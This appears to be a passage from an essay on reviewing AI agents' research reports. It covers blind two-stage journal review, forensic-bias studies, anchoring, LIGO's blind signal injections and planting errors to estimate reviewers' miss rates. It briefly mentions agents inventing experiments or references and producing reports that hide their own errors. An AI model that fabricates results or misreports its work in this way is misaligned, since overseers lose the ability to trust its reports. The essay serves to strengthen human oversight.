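A journal could get most of both benefits by reviewing papers in two stages. Authors would still have to disclose their use of AI, but the editor would withhold that statement until a referee had read the paper and recorded her score and reasons. The editor would then release the statement, the code and the complete logs, and someone would check the paper against them for faults such as invented experiments or references.

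After the audit, the referee may change her score only if she names a specific fault. Otherwise the second stage would reintroduce the prejudice that the first kept out. A second person could do the audit, so that the referee isn't checking a paper she has already praised.

Keeping both scores would also let the journal measure prejudice. Suppose the audit finds nothing wrong with 50 agent-written papers and 50 human-written ones, but referees still want to lower the agent-written papers' scores by an average of 0.8 points and the human-written papers' scores by 0.1. The editor would have good reason to suspect that the label, and not the audit, caused most of the drop.

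The journal should also audit some papers by people, chosen at random. If 5% of all papers contain invented results and the editor audits 100 papers by agents and none by people, she will find about five cases, all of them by agents. Her records will suggest that only AI invents data, whether or not she believed it at the start.

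## Judging before seeing the AI's answer, and planting known errors

The epidemiologist eventually has to read the agent's result, but she can control what she looks at first, as forensic scientists have learned to do. A colleague can also test her by secretly putting known errors into the reports she reads, much as physicists have tested each other with fake signals.

### Fingerprint experts who contradicted themselves

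In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield, and several other experts confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the case to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. For each expert, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in 2000. A colleague then gave the expert the same pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked for a judgement based only on the prints. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested at an unknown time, so they took this for ordinary work.

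One expert again called the prints a match. Three said they definitely didn't match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The researchers didn't show the experts any old prints without the story, so some might have changed their minds even without it. But Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) found in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* that examiners who saw the same prints again, under conditions meant to minimise bias, repeated about 90% of their decisions that two prints did or didn't match. If examiners change 10% of such decisions, four or more of the five experts would change their minds in only about one in 2,000 experiments, so ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain the changes. The story was extreme, though, because it practically told the experts the answer.

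A follow-up used more ordinary information, such as that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. But slides from the National Academies show only six examiners, with eight sets of prints each. With at most 48 judgements, 17% is too close to 10% to show much.

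A computer's answer can also influence examiners. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which examiners received a list of possible matches from a fingerprint database, supposedly with the best match first. The researchers had shuffled the list, but the examiners still spent longer on the top print and more often called it a match.

In one experiment, 149 people recruited online compared a robber's face with three others. Each face came with a randomly assigned "confidence score", supposedly from facial recognition software. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants on average rated the face scored 98 at 4.21 for similarity to the robber, the face scored 90 at 3.58, and the face scored 84 at 3.20. The scores changed how similar the faces looked, but apparently not whom participants accused, since they were about equally likely to accuse each of the three. Most participants also did badly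 on an attention check, so trained examiners might behave differently.

### The evidence before the suspect

A laboratory can hide a suspect's criminal record from a fingerprint examiner because she doesn't need it. But she has to see the suspect's fingerprint, and she may then look at a smudge in the print from the crime scene and see whatever feature the suspect's finger has in that place.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking:

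1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone. She records its features and how sure she is of each.
2. She then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. She logs any later change to her original description, and can make only a limited number or kind of changes.

An older version of the procedure allowed any change as long as the examiner documented it. Dror and colleagues objected that documentation makes a biased change easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They suggested several possible limits, such as letting examiners add features but not delete them. Another option would let an examiner freely revise a feature she had marked as doubtful, but if she wanted to change one she had called certain, a second examiner would have to review it blind.

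The FBI moved towards a linear approach partly because of the Mayfield error, according to Dror (2025) in *Biased and Biasing*. A later version of the procedure also covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers laboratories a worksheet for this.

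The letter that proposed the procedure contains no test of whether it makes examiners more accurate. The argument for using it is that experiments show bias and that it adds little work, since the examiner has to study both prints anyway.

If the epidemiologist wants a co-author to check the agent's work, she should also keep her own verdict to herself until the co-author has reached one. Dror describes a 2024 case in which an Oregon court excluded evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew what they were.

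### Writing down a prediction

For the epidemiologist, the raw data are like the print from the crime scene, and the agent's report is like the suspect's print. Before opening the report, she could give a colleague a dated note:

| What she records | Example |
|---|---|
| Her predicted result | Blood pressure is 1 to 5 points higher among night workers |
| How sure she is | 70% sure that it is higher at all |
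| What would count as an error | Dropping over 5% of employees without comparing the shifts; ignoring age; treating repeated readings as different people |
| What she sees in the data | Her own rough plot of 200 randomly chosen records |

The agent dropped 412 of the 6,000 employees, or 6.9%, so her own rule requires her to find out how many of them worked nights, whether or not she likes the result. If she had opened the report first, she could have decided that 6.9% was a normal loss.

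The prediction also establishes beforehand which results count as expected. Without it, she might see a 3-point gap and feel she had known it all along, or see no gap and remember having had doubts.

She should then open the agent's exclusions and code first, then its estimates, and its explanation last. If the agent posts a summary in the chat window or names its file "night_work_effect_confirmed", she will know the answer before she has written anything. To prevent this, the colleague could have the agent save its work under a neutral name and post nothing.

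On some tasks, she can make a complete judgement of her own. If the agent has sorted 500 patients' notes by whether they mention poor sleep, she can sort 50 of them before seeing its labels. Where their labels differ, a third person can read the note without knowing which label is the agent's.

People who record a judgement first may still abandon a correct one. Participants in Recchia's and Rahman's experiments gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, but often accepted its wrong ones. None of those experiments had a comparison group that skipped the first judgement, so we can't tell whether making one helped.

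This is a good reason to borrow the forensic limits on later changes. If the epidemiologist was certain beforehand that large exclusions need checking, she shouldn't be able to waive the check just because the agent explains them fluently. A colleague who hasn't seen the result could decide whether to waive it.

### Whether people cling to their first judgement

Writing down a judgement could also make people too reluctant to change it. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the tendency to start from an initial figure and adjust it too little.

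Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested for anchoring in a randomised trial with 108 researchers who had, or were studying for, a PhD in computer science. Each reviewed a made-up paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. An animated graph showed the paper's main result, a rating that rose from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. Half of the reviewers saw the animation, and the others saw only its first frame, in which the rating had risen to just 2.23.

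After the second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and let them revise their scores. Reviewers had no reason to hold the fault against the authors, who had not caused it.

| Score | Frozen graph | Same reviewers after seeing the animation | Reviewers who saw the animation from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, from 1 to 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
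| How well the evidence supports the conclusions, from 1 to 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores didn't differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the animation all along. For the overall score, the gap was 0.13 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly −0.4 to 0.7. If nobody had changed their score, the gap would have been 0.52, so the result is consistent with both no anchoring and complete anchoring.

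The evidence scores are more reassuring, because reviewers adjusted them by the full difference. The uncertainty is small enough to rule out complete anchoring, but not partial anchoring. Liu and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison when they registered the study.

The reviewers could also change their scores easily, because only the experimenter had seen the first ones and the supposed fault gave them an excuse. Someone who has told her whole department what she expects may defend her prediction harder, so the epidemiologist should probably show her note only to the colleague who keeps it.

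### Imagining the opposite result

An evaluator who already knows the result can still ask how she would have judged the same work if it had come out the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argue that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They tested whether considering the opposite changes how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. As described earlier, doing so removed people's extra trust in the death penalty study they agreed with.

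The question works best if it is specific. The epidemiologist could ask herself, "If dropping these 412 people had made the gap disappear, would I have accepted it?" If not, she has a check to do. This differs from asking an AI for arguments for both answers, as Recchia's team did, because those arguments are about whether the result is true, while her question is only about whether she would have checked harder if the result had gone the other way.

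The colleague could swap the labels on the day and night workers and have the AI agent write up the reversed result, so nobody has to imagine it. Some co-authors would read the real report and others the reversed one, and all of them would list their objections before learning which they had read. If only the readers of the reversed report object to the missing 412 people, the objection still applies to the real report, because the method is the same.

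### LIGO's secret signals

All these precautions depend on the evaluator to find the errors, and she can't know how many she has missed. Scientists at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had a similar problem. Until 2015 nobody had directly detected a gravitational wave, so they had no real signals to test their methods on.

They solved this by moving the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) describes thousands of these "injections" at scheduled, recorded times, plus a few blind ones that the analysts learned about only after finishing their search. Until then, the analysts didn't know whether there were any blind injections, since the number could have been zero (*All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run*, 2010).

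On September 16, 2010, both LIGO sites detected a strong signal. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog. According to LIGO, they knew it might be fake, because a few selected members were allowed to plant signals and had sealed the details in an envelope. The scientists analysed it as if it were real.

Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, estimated how often noise could produce such a signal. They shifted the data from the two sites against each other by multiples of five seconds, so that no real wave could show up in both at once. They found five equally strong coincidences in the equivalent of 200,000 years of data, or one every 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of event, the estimate became about one every 7,000 years.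 They also ruled out earthquakes, storms and a loud burst of noise nine seconds earlier.

The scientists wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On March 14, 2011, in front of about 300 people, they opened the envelope and learned that the Big Dog was a fake. The injection was supposed to look exactly like a real wave, so the vote wasn't a mistake, and the exercise showed that their methods could find a real wave.

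*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes an earlier exercise in which a signal was planted while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking one of the sites. A rule for excluding poor data removed the signal from the main list of events. The team had planned to search the excluded periods too, but learned the details of the planted signals before doing so. The exercise therefore couldn't show whether they would have found the signal on their own.

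The possibility of a fake also affected people's expectations. Whether scientists believed an event was real or fake, the injections gave them a reason to doubt that belief. Slides from LIGO (2017) joke about scientists torn between staying up all night for a Nobel Prize and dismissing the event as a fake to get some sleep.

But planted errors could also make people too sceptical. When the first real gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, many or all of the scientists who knew about it assumed it was another fake, according to an internal LIGO report. An evaluator who finds a serious error in an agent's report might dismiss it as a test. She should treat every error as real until her colleague tells her otherwise.

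### Planting errors in an agent's reports

Suppose the epidemiologist has agreed to a test and has a large batch of agent reports to review. Her colleague uses her written predictions to sort the reports into those with expected results and those with unexpected results, and plants 20 errors in each group.

The two groups need the same mixture of errors, such as wrong sample sizes, mislabelled columns and missing adjustments for age. Otherwise the epidemiologist might do better in one group just because its errors were easier to find. A planted error also shouldn't reverse a result, since that could turn an expected result into an unexpected one. The colleague has to change every copy of a number, including those in the logs, or the epidemiologist could find the error by comparing files. Most importantly, the colleague must remove all the planted errors before anyone uses the reports.

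Suppose the epidemiologist finds 18 of the 20 errors (90%) in the unexpected results and 12 of the 20 (60%) in the expected ones. This suggests that she reads expected results less critically. If she were equally careful with both, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, so a second round would be worthwhile. The colleague should also count her false alarms, in case she objects to more things in unexpected results whether or not they are wrong.

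Planting errors may improve her reviewing as well as measure it. Dror notes that people are more likely to miss things that are rare, and a good agent's errors may be rare. Planting makes errors more common, so she may find fewer than 60% once the test is over and they become less common again.

### Estimating how many errors remain

The planted errors also provide an estimate of how many natural errors, meaning the agent's own, she has missed:

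natural errors in total ≈ natural errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

Suppose she also finds 9 natural errors among the expected results and 9 among the unexpected ones. She found 12 of the 20 planted errors among the expected results, so the estimated total of natural errors there is 9 × 20/12, or 15, and about 6 remain. She found 18 of the 20 among the unexpected results, so the estimate there is 9 × 20/18, or 10, and about one remains. Without the planted errors, she would have only the two equal counts and couldn't tell that more errors probably remain among the expected results.

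These estimates are rough. Finding 12 of the 20 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%, which would put the total number of natural errors in the expected results between 12 and 23. The estimates are even less certain when reviewers find very few planted errors, as Emerson's did. If the epidemiologist had found only 2 of the 20, each natural error she found would count as ten in the estimate.

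The formula also assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. If she finds 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the natural ones, the 9 natural errors she found are out of 30, and 21 remain instead of 6.

An AI's own errors are probably harder to find than planted ones. If a colleague plants an error by altering a number, that number may contradict a sentence on the next page. An agent that makes a mistake early on builds the rest of the report around it, so the text, tables and graphs all agree. Training on people's approval may also have removed mainly the errors that reviewers notice, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. And if the agent describes an experiment it never ran, someone who reads only the report cannot find out, however many planted errors she catches.

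Planting can also introduce unintended errors. LIGO's team created the Big Dog with old software that had two bugs. They meant to imitate a neutron star merging with a black hole, but the signal looked more like two black holes merging, in the wrong part of the sky.

The colleague can make planted errors more realistic by introducing them before the agent finishes its analysis. For example, she could alter the agent's code so that it treats three readings from one employee as readings from three people, then let the agent complete the analysis and write the report. The agent might correct the error, so she has to check that it is still there at the end. She could also reuse mistakes that audits have found in the same agent's earlier work, and calculate a separate detection rate for each type of error.

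Someone else could test the assumption directly by thoroughly auditing a few of the expected results, using the code and logs. If the audit shows that the epidemiologist found only 4 of the 10 natural errors in those reports, her detection rate for the agent's own errors is closer to 40% than 60%. The 9 natural errors she found would then imply a total of about 22, with 13 still to find. The true total could be even higher, since the auditor may also have missed some.
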